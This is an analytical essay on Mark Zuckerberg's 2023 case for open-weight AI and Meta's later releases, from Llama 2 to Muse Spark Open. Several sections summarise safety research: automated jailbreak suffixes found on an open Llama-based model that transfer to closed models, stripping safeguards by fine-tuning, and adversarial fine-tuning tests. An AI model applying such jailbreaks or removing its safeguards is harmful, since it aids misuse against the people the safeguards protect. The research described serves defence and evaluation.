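# Mark Zuckerberg's case for open-source AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast (June 2023), and what Meta did next

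## What Zuckerberg argued in June 2023

Mark Zuckerberg is the founder and chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In part of a long interview with the podcast host Lex Fridman in June 2023, he defended Meta's practice of releasing AI models for outsiders to download and build on. He was confident that releasing the models of the time did more good than harm. He considered them far from superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, and left open what Meta should do with a system closer to it.

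Episode #383 of the *Lex Fridman Podcast* came out on 8 June 2023 and runs for 2 hours 47 minutes. The two men talked in a Meta office building, and the tone is friendly. Both practise jiu-jitsu, Fridman calls Zuckerberg a friend, and Fridman seldom presses a question that Zuckerberg sidesteps. AI takes up about 45 minutes near the start and another 17 after the two-hour mark. Judging by the outline on the episode's page, each passage comes about five minutes later in the audio edition than in the video.

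### Weights, licences and the first Llama

Zuckerberg and Fridman were discussing Llama, Meta's language model. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word in a sequence and adding it. Its behaviour depends on its weights, or parameters, which are numbers set during training. Only the first Llama was out at the time of the interview, and its largest version had 65 billion parameters. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't see what they do with it. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour.

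An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify, subject to a licence. The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, keeps the weights private, and others use the model through a product or a paid API. This lets the developer monitor for abuse, fix faults and block particular users, which it can't do when people run their own copies of a model.

"Open source" is an older software term for programs that anyone may use, study, change and share for any purpose. Zuckerberg applies it more loosely to Llama, and many people object. The first Llama did not meet the definition because its licence ruled out commercial use, and in the interview he describes a "limited" open source release (0:19). Later licences allowed more but kept some restrictions. Nover, in *Why Meta opened up*, reports the purists' complaint that companies with 700 million monthly users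 need Meta's permission and other users must disclose known dangers. Fortune (2025) reported that many people still denied Llama the name. The dispute has some bearing on Zuckerberg's argument because he relies on the record of open-source databases and web servers. Programmers can read a web server's code line by line, but they cannot read Llama's 65 billion numbers that way.

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), published on 24 February, announced the model in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Meta said it wanted to help researchers who lacked the computing power to train such a model themselves. It would grant access case by case to applicants from universities, government, civil society and industrial laboratories. According to Fortune (2023), the company was not yet using Llama in its own products. A few months earlier, it had quickly withdrawn another model, Galactica,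 after researchers found that it gave biased and inaccurate answers. Nover reports that Meta's lawyers warned of trouble with regulators if Llama was released, but that Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, argued for release and Zuckerberg sided with him.

Despite the approval process, someone put the full model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, within days. Guzman (2023), in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I.*, describes the argument that followed. Supporters of openness hoped that outside testers would find flaws and biases, while critics expected bad actors to manipulate the tools. Meta said that it would continue its open research. In the interview, Zuckerberg is relaxed about the leak. He says that Meta had shared the model with so many researchers that "it did leave the building" (0:33), and that reputable companies had respected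 the ban on commercial use. This is some evidence about reputable companies but none about the people who ignore licences, who were the ones the critics worried about.

Two of those critics, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Zuckerberg on 6 June, two days before the episode appeared. The senators, who led the US Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), accused Meta of releasing Llama without any meaningful assessment of the risk. As an example, they said that Llama wrote a note from someone pretending to be the recipient's son and in need of money, which ChatGPT had refused to write. The sixth of their nine questions was whether Meta had any policy for withholding a model from the public, such as when it became highly capable at particular tasks or passed a certain size. VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's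 commitment to open science at a company meeting. Neither he nor Fridman mentions the letter in the passages on open source, but those passages come close to answering the question about withholding models.

Fridman asks about the next Llama (0:30). Zuckerberg replies that Meta is building in the latest safety precautions, training on more data from its own services, and preparing the model to run Meta's products as well as other people's. On whether Meta will release it openly, he says the question is "how to do it" (0:32) and that he has no news to announce (0:34). The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI*, written at the time, took this to mean that Meta was undecided but leaning towards release. Llama 2 came out less than six weeks later.

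### The reasons for openness

Zuckerberg makes his case for open-source AI across several passages of the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Mark Zuckerberg* episode. His reasons include benefits to Meta and to everyone else.

Zuckerberg begins with hiring (0:19). He says the best AI researchers want to know that they can share their work, and that Meta offers them this freedom along with industrial-scale computing. This is a benefit to Meta, and a plausible one, since Meta recruits from universities, where publishing is the norm. But it supports open research more than open weights. A company can publish a paper about a model without releasing the weights. In February 2023, Meta let anyone read the Llama paper but required an application for the weights. Hiring is a reason to open the weights only if good researchers insist on that too, and Zuckerberg does not say that they do.

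Zuckerberg's next reason is cost (0:21 to 0:23). Some years earlier, Meta had published its server and data centre designs through the Open Compute Project, expecting that if more people used the designs, more people would improve them, and Meta's own operations would become cheaper. He says this worked, and he sees the same thing happening with Llama. Outside programmers had written llama.cpp, a more efficient version of the software that runs Llama, so that the model would work on an ordinary laptop. Meta could then run its own copies with far less computing power.

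Open release gives a student with a laptop a capable model for free, and gives Meta engineering it did not pay for. David Evan Harris, a former research manager at Meta who had moved to the University of California, Berkeley, described Meta's gain more critically, telling Nover that openness "gets a lot of people to do free labor for Meta". The saving depends on outsiders publishing their improvements, which a licence to use the weights cannot guarantee. Fridman also presents the burst of outside work on Llama as following the leak, so at least part of the benefit Zuckerberg describes may have come from a wider distribution than Meta had authorised.

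Zuckerberg also argues for open source on safety grounds (0:25). He says open-source software tends to be more secure because more people examine it and find the holes, whereas a company working alone ends up relying on secrecy. He expects open release to make it easier, in the same way, to get AI models to behave as people intend. If he is right, the public gets safer systems and Meta gets free testing, a benefit he mentions himself (0:32). He offers no evidence beyond the analogy that what is true of readable code is also true of model weights.

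Zuckerberg's last reason is that open source would keep power over AI from being concentrated in a few organisations. He says few can train a leading model because it takes hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of infrastructure, and that it would be better if many could build such technology (0:20). Fridman later asks whether building a superintelligent system would make Zuckerberg the most powerful man in the world, and whether the power would corrupt him (2:17). Zuckerberg replies without discussing his own character, saying that the world would be badly served if only a few organisations had such a system. Judging from history, he thinks lopsided advances lead to strange situations.

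Of all his reasons, this one is most clearly about the public good. Even the two senators who criticized the Llama release acknowledge in their letter that concentrating AI expertise in a few companies could stifle competition and entrench the large ones. Zuckerberg has also continued to make this argument. Fortune (2026) reports that he warned in an August 2026 essay that concentrated control of superintelligence would leave everyone else worse off.

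Open weights only partly solve this problem, however, because they spread the use of AI much further than the ability to make it. Someone who downloads Llama can use and adapt it but still cannot afford to train its successor. For the next model, they depend on Meta, or another company with a similar budget, to keep paying for training and giving away the result.

Meta also had a competitive interest in seeing power spread out, because in 2023 it was behind in AI. Analytics India Magazine took that to be the whole explanation. Its article on the interview compared Meta with OpenAI four years earlier, which had released its GPT-2 model but later kept GPT-4 closed. The article noted that the White House had left Meta out of a meeting for leading AI companies, and predicted that Meta would also close its models once they were good enough. This explanation doesn't refute Zuckerberg's points about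 cost or power, but it does affect how long one should expect the policy to last. A company that is behind gives up little by releasing its model and gains outside help. If it catches up, the model is worth more as a secret, and the company's commercial interests may begin to favor keeping it closed.

Zuckerberg says Meta does not open-source everything, and he gives the core code of the WhatsApp and Instagram apps as an example (0:28). He says app code is too specific to be useful to many other people. Server designs are more general tools, as is Memcache, a system for fetching data quickly and one of the last things he programmed for the company himself. Some language models now seem to him to be general tools too.

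That distinction is reasonable, but it is about usefulness and has nothing to do with safety. If public inspection makes software more secure, a widely used messaging app would seem to be a good candidate for it. The distinction also suits Meta's business. Meta makes most of its money from advertising in its apps, and their code is what a competitor would most like to have. Llama was on the other side of the distinction in 2023, since it improved Meta's products but was not a product Meta sold.

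### The superintelligence condition

Zuckerberg says all of this applies at the present stage, which he considers early for two reasons. He says nobody looks at Llama and thinks it is close to superintelligence (0:25). He also points to its size. Llama has 65 billion parameters, and he understands GPT-4 to be about ten times bigger, though he adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly. He believes Google's PaLM is also about ten times bigger (0:24).

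For PaLM he was roughly right, since its largest version had 540 billion parameters, a little over eight times Llama's 65 billion. But size is a poor guide to ability, and Meta's own research is among the best evidence for that. *LLaMA*, the paper that introduced the model, reports that the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's older GPT-3 on most benchmarks despite being ten times smaller, and that the 65-billion-parameter version was competitive with the largest PaLM.

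Longer training made this possible. Models learn from tokens, which are pieces of words, and earlier research had recommended about 200 billion tokens for a model with 10 billion parameters, or 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained its smallest Llama, with 7 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens, or about 143 per parameter, and the paper found that performance at this size was still improving. Zuckerberg partly acknowledges this when he calls the Llama models "very efficient" (0:24). He was surely right that Llama was not a superintelligence, but its parameter count was not a good reason to think so, and a release limit based on parameter count would have been easy to get around.

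Zuckerberg's support for open-sourcing today's models does not commit Meta to doing the same with systems closer to superintelligence. He says Meta would have to discuss the matter a lot more and that "we haven't made a decision yet" (0:28). When the subject comes up again, he leans further towards openness, saying there is a good chance it will still be the right approach for such systems, though the debate would be different (2:18). He then repeats that he has "certainly" not decided (2:20).

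The condition is in tension with the argument about power. Concentrated control matters more as the technology becomes more capable, so if it would be bad for a few companies to hold a superintelligence, the argument is strongest for the systems Zuckerberg reserves the right to withhold. The two positions are consistent, because the danger of release may also grow, and may grow faster. But he never says how he would weigh these two risks and so leaves the decision for later.

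The condition also leaves out the harms that Zuckerberg regards as most certain. When discussing existential risk, he worries that people pay too much attention to remote catastrophes and too little to fraud and scams, which he says are "almost certain" to get worse (2:12). Those harms do not require a superintelligence, so a model can be far from superhuman and still cause the harms the senators wrote about, which were spam, fraud and malware.

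Zuckerberg could put the decision off partly because he expected to have time. He tended to think that something like general intelligence would require another set of fundamental advances (0:40, 1:09), though some people believed that making existing language models larger would be enough. When Fridman asked him to name a year, he called any answer speculation (2:20) and sketched two extremes. The field might be one or two breakthroughs away from something far more advanced, or it might follow the more usual pattern, in which excitement gives way to disappointment and the next big step takes five, ten or fifteen years. He guessed that breakthroughs would not arrive every six months, but he put "very wide error bars" on that guess (2:22) and would not say how many were needed.

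This was a fair statement of uncertainty for mid-2023. It fits less well with his assurance that people "will have time to debate" openness before the question becomes pressing (2:20), which holds under the slow scenario but may fail under the fast one. By August 2026 he had adopted a much shorter timeline. Meta's essay on concentrated control, *The Future is for Everyone*, predicts that people will be using superintelligence within a few years.

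### Who decides, and by what measure

Zuckerberg does not give a test for this condition in the interview. He speaks of models "approaching" superhuman intelligence and of getting "a couple of steps closer" without saying what would count as a step. In 2023 he relies on general agreement that Llama is not close. That is enough while the gap is obvious, but as it narrows, informed people will disagree and a test will be needed.

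His other remarks make the threshold harder to find. He suggests that companies and stock markets are already more intelligent than any single person (2:24 to 2:26). He means to reassure listeners that people can live with such things and benefit from them, but by that definition superintelligence has existed for a long time. He also argues that a system's autonomy is more dangerous than its intelligence (2:15), which would require a different measurement. The senators had named two things in their question that one could check, ability at particular tasks and number of parameters, but he does not commit to either.

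The test matters more for open models than for closed ones because an open release can't be undone. If OpenAI finds that a closed model is more dangerous than it thought, it can restrict the model the same day. The senators argue that once Llama's weights are public, bad actors will always have them. Before releasing an open model, a developer therefore has to judge how close it is to the threshold, allowing for what other people might later do with it through fine-tuning.

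Zuckerberg variously uses "we", "I" and "people" for who makes that judgement. He mentions a public debate but no regulator, outside evaluator or board with the authority to stop a release. The decision on Llama 2 gives some idea of what "we" meant in practice. Fortune (2024) reports that Meta was deadlocked over whether to release the model openly, and that Zuckerberg, who is also the controlling shareholder, heard from supporters, opponents and people in between. By LeCun's account, he then settled the matter himself: "Okay, we're just going to do it." Even if the decision was sound, one man chose how widely to share a technology that, by his own argument, a few people should not control.

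## Does open release make AI safer?

Open release has helped safety researchers, and some of what they learned from open models applies to closed ones. It also gives everyone who downloads a model control of its safeguards, including the people those safeguards are meant to stop. How much that matters depends on what the model can do, so even if releasing Llama openly made AI safer in 2023, releasing a far more capable model in 2026 might not.

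### The software analogy

Zuckerberg's example is open-source software, where programmers read the code, find security holes and report or fix them. Maintainers then publish a new version, and users install it. Even with software this sometimes fails, because people don't always read the code they have access to. Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that exposed passwords and keys on many web servers, was in public code for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014.

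Faults are harder to find in a model's weights than in source code. A mistake in a program is in particular lines, and someone who understands them can explain what is wrong, but a language model's tendency to help with a scam is spread across billions of numbers that no person wrote. Outsiders can still learn a good deal by testing the model with thousands of prompts, measuring what happens inside it, and changing parts of it to see the effect. If these tests find no fault, however, that may only mean that nobody tried the right prompt.

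Faults are also harder to repair in a model than in ordinary software. The usual remedy is more training, which may suppress bad behaviour for the prompts people tested and leave it in place for others. Outsiders have no simple way to combine their repairs. Open-source programmers send corrections to a shared body of code, but each group that fine-tunes Llama ends up with a separate model. Fridman, passing on a suggestion from LeCun, asked whether the public might fine-tune models together, the way people edit Wikipedia. Zuckerberg found the idea compelling but said he hadn't worked out how to do it (0:36). Meta instead looked at what outside groups had tried and learned from the best ideas (0:34).

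The analogy is weakest on users' incentive to install a fix. People who run web servers have a reason to install security updates because a hole endangers them, but a missing safeguard in a language model mostly endangers someone else. A fraudster whose copy of Llama writes convincing scam letters has no reason to replace it with a version that refuses, and Meta can't recall the old copy.

Meta does not fully follow the analogy. Zuckerberg dismissed reliance on secrecy as "security through obscurity" (0:26), but Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), which covers a closed model, withholds the full list of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse because disclosure would weaken them. This precaution is sensible, though it relies on a small amount of secrecy.

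### What researchers have done with open weights

Model weights are still much more useful to researchers than a chat window. A scientist who has the weights can inspect a model's internal activity as it answers, and can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later. Companies that sell closed models seldom allow that kind of inspection and can withdraw a model at any time.

Within two months of the interview, outside researchers used the open weights of a Llama-based chatbot to find a weakness in several companies' models, much as Zuckerberg had predicted. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues worked with Vicuna, which academics had built on the first Llama. They used a program to search for text that would make Vicuna answer harmful requests, then tried the same text on closed models whose weights they had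 never seen. It worked in more than 80% of attempts on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and about two-thirds on Google's PaLM 2, but only about 2% on Anthropic's Claude 2. The researchers warned the companies before publishing, but a criminal could have run the same search on the same weights without telling anyone.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, depends even more directly on access to the weights. In 2024 Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 tools that any university could use to break down the internal activity of the open-weight Gemma 2 models into features people can try to understand. Anthropic had published similar work on Claude 3 Sonnet a few months earlier, but outsiders could not run their own experiments on that model's internals because it was closed.

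These benefits are substantial and support having some fairly capable open models, but they are a weaker reason for each company to release its best one. Much of this research can be done on models that are a year or two old, and a developer can give selected researchers access to a newer one, as Meta tried to do with Llama before the leak. However, findings from an older model may not hold for its successors.

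### The next best alternative

Zuckerberg suggested a standard for judging the risks, although he was discussing the AIs in Meta's own products at the time. He said no such system would be perfect, so the aim was to make it no easier to use for wrongdoing than "the next best alternative" (1:11). He noted that people still had Google. In July 2024 he applied nearly the same standard to open weights in his letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, published with Llama 3.1. He proposed asking whether a model enables more harm than information people could quickly find with a search engine.

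Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues had turned this idea into a method a few months earlier, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They called the added harm marginal risk. To estimate it, an analyst names a specific threat, then works out how serious it already is without open models and how well existing defences cope. The analyst then asks what harm open models add, how hard it would be to defend against, and which assumptions the answer rests on. The researchers found that many studies of the dangers had skipped some of these steps. In their worked examples, they judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws automatically and considerable for fake sexual images of real people.

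The method is a useful check on alarming demonstrations. The senators' example, a note from someone pretending to be the recipient's son, shows little marginal risk because anyone can write such a note without AI. A stronger complaint would have been that a model can write thousands of these notes, tailor each one to its target, and continue the conversation when someone replies.

But the answer changes as models improve, because search engines change little by comparison. Search returns documents, and the user still has to understand them, notice what is missing and work out why an attempt failed. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) measures that kind of practical help and covers problems that arise in laboratory work. Expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22%. Meta reports a score of 52% for Muse Spark 1.1. If Meta scored the test in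 the same way, its model did much better than specialists who could search the internet. "People still have Google" is now a weak argument, although the test can't show that a novice with the model would succeed in a real laboratory.

Muse Spark's cybersecurity results are mixed. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the original model solved 65% at the first attempt, and version 1.1 solved 93%. On the harder ExploitGym, version 1.1 scored 0.8%, against 14.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. An attacker who could choose any of these models would gain little from Meta's on ExploitGym's tasks. But GPT-5.5 is closed, and the more relevant comparison for an open release is with other models that people can already download. Meta's summary table includes none of those.

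Comparing each release with existing open models also has a drawback, because every released model becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Many releases that each add very little risk could together add a great deal, without anyone having decided to accept the total.

### Safeguards that survive release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, recognises that open-weight models are valuable for research and for people with fewer resources, but finds that their misuse is harder to prevent and trace. Anyone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards through further training. A test of how often the released model refuses dangerous requests therefore measures only the behaviour of the unmodified version.

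OpenAI tried to measure the worst-case risks of its gpt-oss models before releasing them in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues acted as a well-equipped attacker would and made the larger model as capable as they could in biology and hacking. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "high" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, it was at most slightly more capable in biology. OpenAI took these results as support for releasing the weights.

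That is the right kind of test, because it covers the model an attacker could end up with. The result is only an estimate, though. OpenAI was judging its own product, although outside experts reviewed the method, and someone may later find a better way to draw out the same model's abilities. The finding also applies only to gpt-oss, and a more capable model could fail the same test.

Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing required and did not noticeably weaken the models' other abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on relevant text. The filtering withstood 300 million tokens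 of this training, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had.

This is the most encouraging result so far for open weights, because the protection is part of the model itself. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information it was given, for instance through a search tool, and modern agents search routinely. The method also works better for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave papers on pathogens out of the training data and still have a useful assistant, but finding a software flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it.

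### More computing power against less

Zuckerberg's other reply to the risk of misuse, in the July 2024 letter, was that if everyone has access to similar generations of AI, governments and institutions with more computing power will be able to check bad actors with less. This argument does not depend on safeguards in the model. He had already raised the idea in the interview, when discussing networks of fake accounts, some of them run by states. He said he was optimistic as long as Meta could keep "putting more compute power against it" and remained among the leaders in AI (1:06).

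Meta has relevant experience, but its position is unusually favourable because it runs the service where the attack takes place, can see how accounts behave, and can delete them. Its measure of success is also narrower than society's. Zuckerberg said the aim was to make attacks on Meta inefficient, and that determined adversaries then go to other services (1:12). That is a good result for Meta, but it moves the harm elsewhere, perhaps to a company with fewer computers.

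The argument works best for software. A large company can run the same model as its attackers on its own code for longer and fix the flaws it finds before anyone exploits them. Defenders together have enormous computing power, but little of it protects hospitals and small businesses, which may run old systems, lack the staff to install fixes, and learn of a flaw only after criminals have used it.

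In other cases the difficulty of defence has little to do with computing. A scam may arrive by telephone, where the person answering is the only defender. Once someone has circulated a fake sexual image, more computing can't undo the harm. Biology is the most serious example. AI may help to design a vaccine quickly, but people still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions of others, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. More computing power would shorten only some of the defenders' work.

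Zuckerberg has since put more weight on the balance of power, which he called "the foundation of safety" in his August 2026 essay. In an interview the following month, reported in The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*, he said he was much more worried about a few laboratories or people controlling such capable systems. That is a serious worry, and safeguards against individual criminals don't address it. But it is an argument for wide access, which a company can provide with a closed model while keeping the ability to monitor and correct it. Open weights add protection against the company itself, which might raise its prices, cut people off or misuse its position. The drawback is that everyone else with a copy is just as independent of the company.

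### Meta's tests of Muse Spark Open

By 2026 Meta had a written procedure for the decision Zuckerberg had left open in 2023. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. It rates risk as critical, high, or moderate and lower, according to how much a model would contribute to a catastrophe in one of these areas. Staff usually test a version without safeguards, add protections, and then assess the remaining risk. The framework is in effect a marginal-risk standard for the worst cases, and is much more definite than anything in the interview. It doesn't cover ordinary fraud, the harm Zuckerberg was most sure would get worse. The final decision also stays inside the company, with its Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk.

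Meta's risk ratings cover how a model is deployed as well as the model itself. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* found the risk of the closed Muse Spark acceptable within the company's own assistant, Meta AI. When Meta offered version 1.1 to outside developers in July 2026, it assessed the risks again. It rated the model without safeguards "high risk" in chemistry and biology, and could not rule out the same rating in cybersecurity. It rated the risk remaining after safeguards "moderate or lower" in every area.

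Some of those safeguards work only because the model is closed. Version 1.1 refused 97.7% of dangerous requests on one biological test, and the training behind such refusals can remain in a downloaded model, at least until someone alters it. But Meta also relied on deterring persistent misuse and studying patterns in users' activity over time, which it can't do when people run the model on their own computers. The favourable rating for version 1.1 is therefore weak evidence that Meta could safely have published its weights.

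Meta did publish the weights of a later model in the same family, Muse Spark Open, on 15 October 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that Meta gave the model additional safety training because open weights raise their own concerns. It reports strong safeguards across the risks Meta measured and says the model met the release thresholds of the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. It refers readers to the model card, the technical summary that accompanies the weights, for detailed results.

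In the announcement, Meta gives no risk rating for the model without its safeguards and does not say whether it repeated its tests after trying to train the safeguards away, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. That omission matters more because Meta invites developers, on the same page, to train the model further for their own purposes. Extra safety training is a good precaution against casual misuse, but unless Meta has shown that it survives further training, it is poor protection against a capable attacker.

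Meta had yet to publish a full evaluation report on the day of release. In April, it had promised that its safety reports would explain where its evaluations fell short and how it had closed the gaps. Its earlier framework calls for a report on each open or closed release "in a timely manner". A short delay does little harm with a closed model, because the company can still act on what readers find. With this release, outsiders would get the full evidence only after Meta could no longer recall the weights.

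The announcement names no outside evaluator, so readers have only Meta's word for its safety claims. Outsiders can now test the model themselves, which is the advantage Zuckerberg claimed for openness, but too late to affect the decision to release it. Meta kept the more advanced Muse Wonder closed, and Meta's Alexandr Wang gave security as one of the reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

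## What Meta released and what it kept closed

Meta released the weights of each new Llama generation from July 2023 to April 2025. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a closed model, and since August 2026 it has published some models while keeping its strongest ones closed. Meta has given both safety and competition as reasons for these decisions. Competition better explains the timing of most of them, although safety concerns have affected how Meta prepared some releases.

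Meta's main language models after the first Llama:

| Date | Model (total parameters) | Weights | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion) | Open | Commercial use allowed; the largest companies need permission |
| 18 April 2024 | Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion) | Open | Much the same |
| 23 July 2024 | Llama 3.1 (8, 70 and 405 billion) | Open | Output may now be used to improve other models |
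| 25 September 2024 | Llama 3.2 (1 to 90 billion) | Open | No rights to the image models for users based in the EU |
| 6 December 2024 | Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | Open | As for Llama 3.1 |
| 5 April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick (109 and 400 billion) | Open | No rights for users based in the EU |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed | Meta's own products; private preview for selected partners |
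| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed | Available to outside developers |
| 5 August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed at launch | Meta promised the weights five days later |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer (30 billion) | Open | Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence |
| 2 September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed | Meta undecided about the weights at launch |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Closed | Developer access and Meta's coding product |
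| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open (816 billion) | Open | Muse Model License, with commercial limits |

### From Llama 2 to Llama 4

Llama 2 came out after Zuckerberg settled the internal dispute over whether to release it. Companies could build products on it without paying, whereas the first Llama's licence had forbidden them to build products at all. When he announced Llama 2, Zuckerberg repeated two of his reasons from the interview, that more developers would mean faster progress and that more scrutiny would make the model safer.

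Two of the Llama 2 licence's conditions protected Meta from competitors and are not explained by safety. A company that already had more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission to use the model, and nobody could use its output to improve another language model. A separate list of forbidden uses covered fraud and malware, but it relied on people obeying it.

Meta delayed one version of Llama 2, the 34-billion-parameter model, because its researchers had not had time to test it thoroughly against attempts at misuse (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). They released the larger 70-billion-parameter model, so their concern was the testing rather than the size.

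On the day Llama 3 came out, Zuckerberg told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that he had not committed to releasing everything. If there were "some qualitative change" in what a model could do, and Meta felt that releasing it would be irresponsible, he said, Meta would not release it. This condition was a little more definite than his 2023 one, because a model might acquire a dangerous ability long before it was a superintelligence. But he did not name the ability, and Meta would still be the judge. When Patel asked about a model that had cost $10 billion, Zuckerberg added a commercial condition, saying Meta would give it away as long as that was helping Meta.

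Zuckerberg's July 2024 letter, published with Llama 3.1, is mostly about business. He wrote that Apple's rules had constrained Meta's apps on phones, and he did not want to depend on a competitor's closed AI in the same way. He hoped Llama would become the industry standard, as the free operating system Linux had. He also said that open release cost Meta little because "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". That was a fair description of Meta in 2024, but the case for openness would weaken if Meta began selling access.

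In March 2025 Meta announced that Llama downloads had passed one billion. The number of users was certainly much smaller, since automated systems download the same files repeatedly, but few other open models had a comparable total. Meta was giving away little that its competitors lacked. Cottier, You and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024) that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones.

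Critics widely panned Llama 4, and Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions of it to improve its published test scores (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). Meta had also announced a much larger model, Behemoth, which it never released. A company may withhold a model because it is disappointing, and the Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that engineers were struggling to improve Behemoth enough.

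Meanwhile, Chinese models were taking over Llama's role. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that worked through problems step by step, under a licence with almost no restrictions. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre and colleagues (2025) found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, over the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers. Meta was getting less in return for giving Llama away if it was no longer going to be the standard.

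### Closing the weights

Zuckerberg signalled the change in a letter on 30 July 2025, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that superintelligence was now in sight and would raise new safety concerns, so Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". On its own, the letter makes it look like he was applying the condition he set in 2023.

He gave investors a second reason on a conference call the same day. He said that some models were becoming too large for most outsiders to use, and that Meta was struggling to decide whether sharing them would mainly help competitors. He also mentioned safety. He said his thinking had not changed much, which was fair, since he had never promised to release everything. But his concern about competitors was very different from his letter a year earlier, which argued that Meta would not lose its advantage by giving a model away.

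On 8 April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, which it had set up the previous year under Alexandr Wang, its new chief AI officer. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described the closed release as a pivot from Meta's earlier strategy. Kahn noted that the model was even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, because few people could use it outside Meta's own products. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

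Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) gives no reason for keeping the weights closed. Meta made its safety case for a model running inside its own assistant, so it may have had doubts about an open release, but it did not say so. Muse Spark was also not obviously closer to superintelligence than its competitors. It scored 89.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, while Kahn gives scores from 92.7% to 94.3% for models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta also acknowledged weaknesses in coding and long autonomous tasks.

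Meta's commercial reason for keeping the weights closed is clearer. It had rebuilt its training methods after Llama 4 and reported that it could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. If Meta had published the weights, competitors could have studied the model's design and built directly on it, though they would not have learned the whole training method.

### The August 2026 essay

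Four months later Meta partly reversed course. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a laptop, and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Meta had made Glimmer by distillation, which means it trained Glimmer to imitate a larger model, Muse Spark. Patience (2026) points out in *Meta Reopens Its Models* that Meta had launched version 1.2 as a closed model only five days before making that promise.

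Zuckerberg explained his thinking in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay Meta published the same day. He argues that because people want different things, no single superintelligence could serve everyone's interests, however well its makers designed it. Instead, he says, safety has to come from many people and institutions having superintelligent systems and checking one another, as they do in a democracy or a market.

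He illustrates this with the example of a lawyer. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court with a bad case. If everyone had one, he thinks, justice would be fairer than it is now, when some people can afford much better lawyers than others. He concludes that it would be most dangerous if leading laboratories trained powerful models and kept them for themselves.

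In 2023 Zuckerberg thought open release was safe because superintelligence was far away, but in 2026 he thinks wide distribution is urgent because superintelligence is near. Both claims can be true, since the first is about the danger of releasing a model and the second is about the danger of withholding it. But he has also changed what he proposes to distribute. In 2023 he defended releasing model weights, while his 2026 essay is mostly about giving people access to AI through free and paid services that Meta would run. The essay gives open models a smaller part and promises only that Meta will resume releasing "some" of them.

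In the lawyer example, everyone needs access to a good service, but nobody outside the company needs the weights. Even with that access, the contest may not be equal. Zuckerberg says in the same essay that people who want more computing power will be able to buy it by auction. If more computing power makes a better lawyer, the richer side will still have the advantage.

Even if Meta gave a billion people equally good assistants, it alone would still decide how to train them and what they refuse to do. Users would be a check on one another but would have little power over Meta. Setting aside the risk of misuse, that is a good argument for publishing the weights of the strongest model.

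The essay includes one limit on Zuckerberg's own power. He writes that neither he nor anyone else should be the sole decision-maker, and that Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. This is an improvement on how he settled the dispute over Llama 2, but the check is limited because Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholders' votes and can therefore decide who sits on the board. Meta did not mention a review by the directors when it announced Muse Spark Open two months later.

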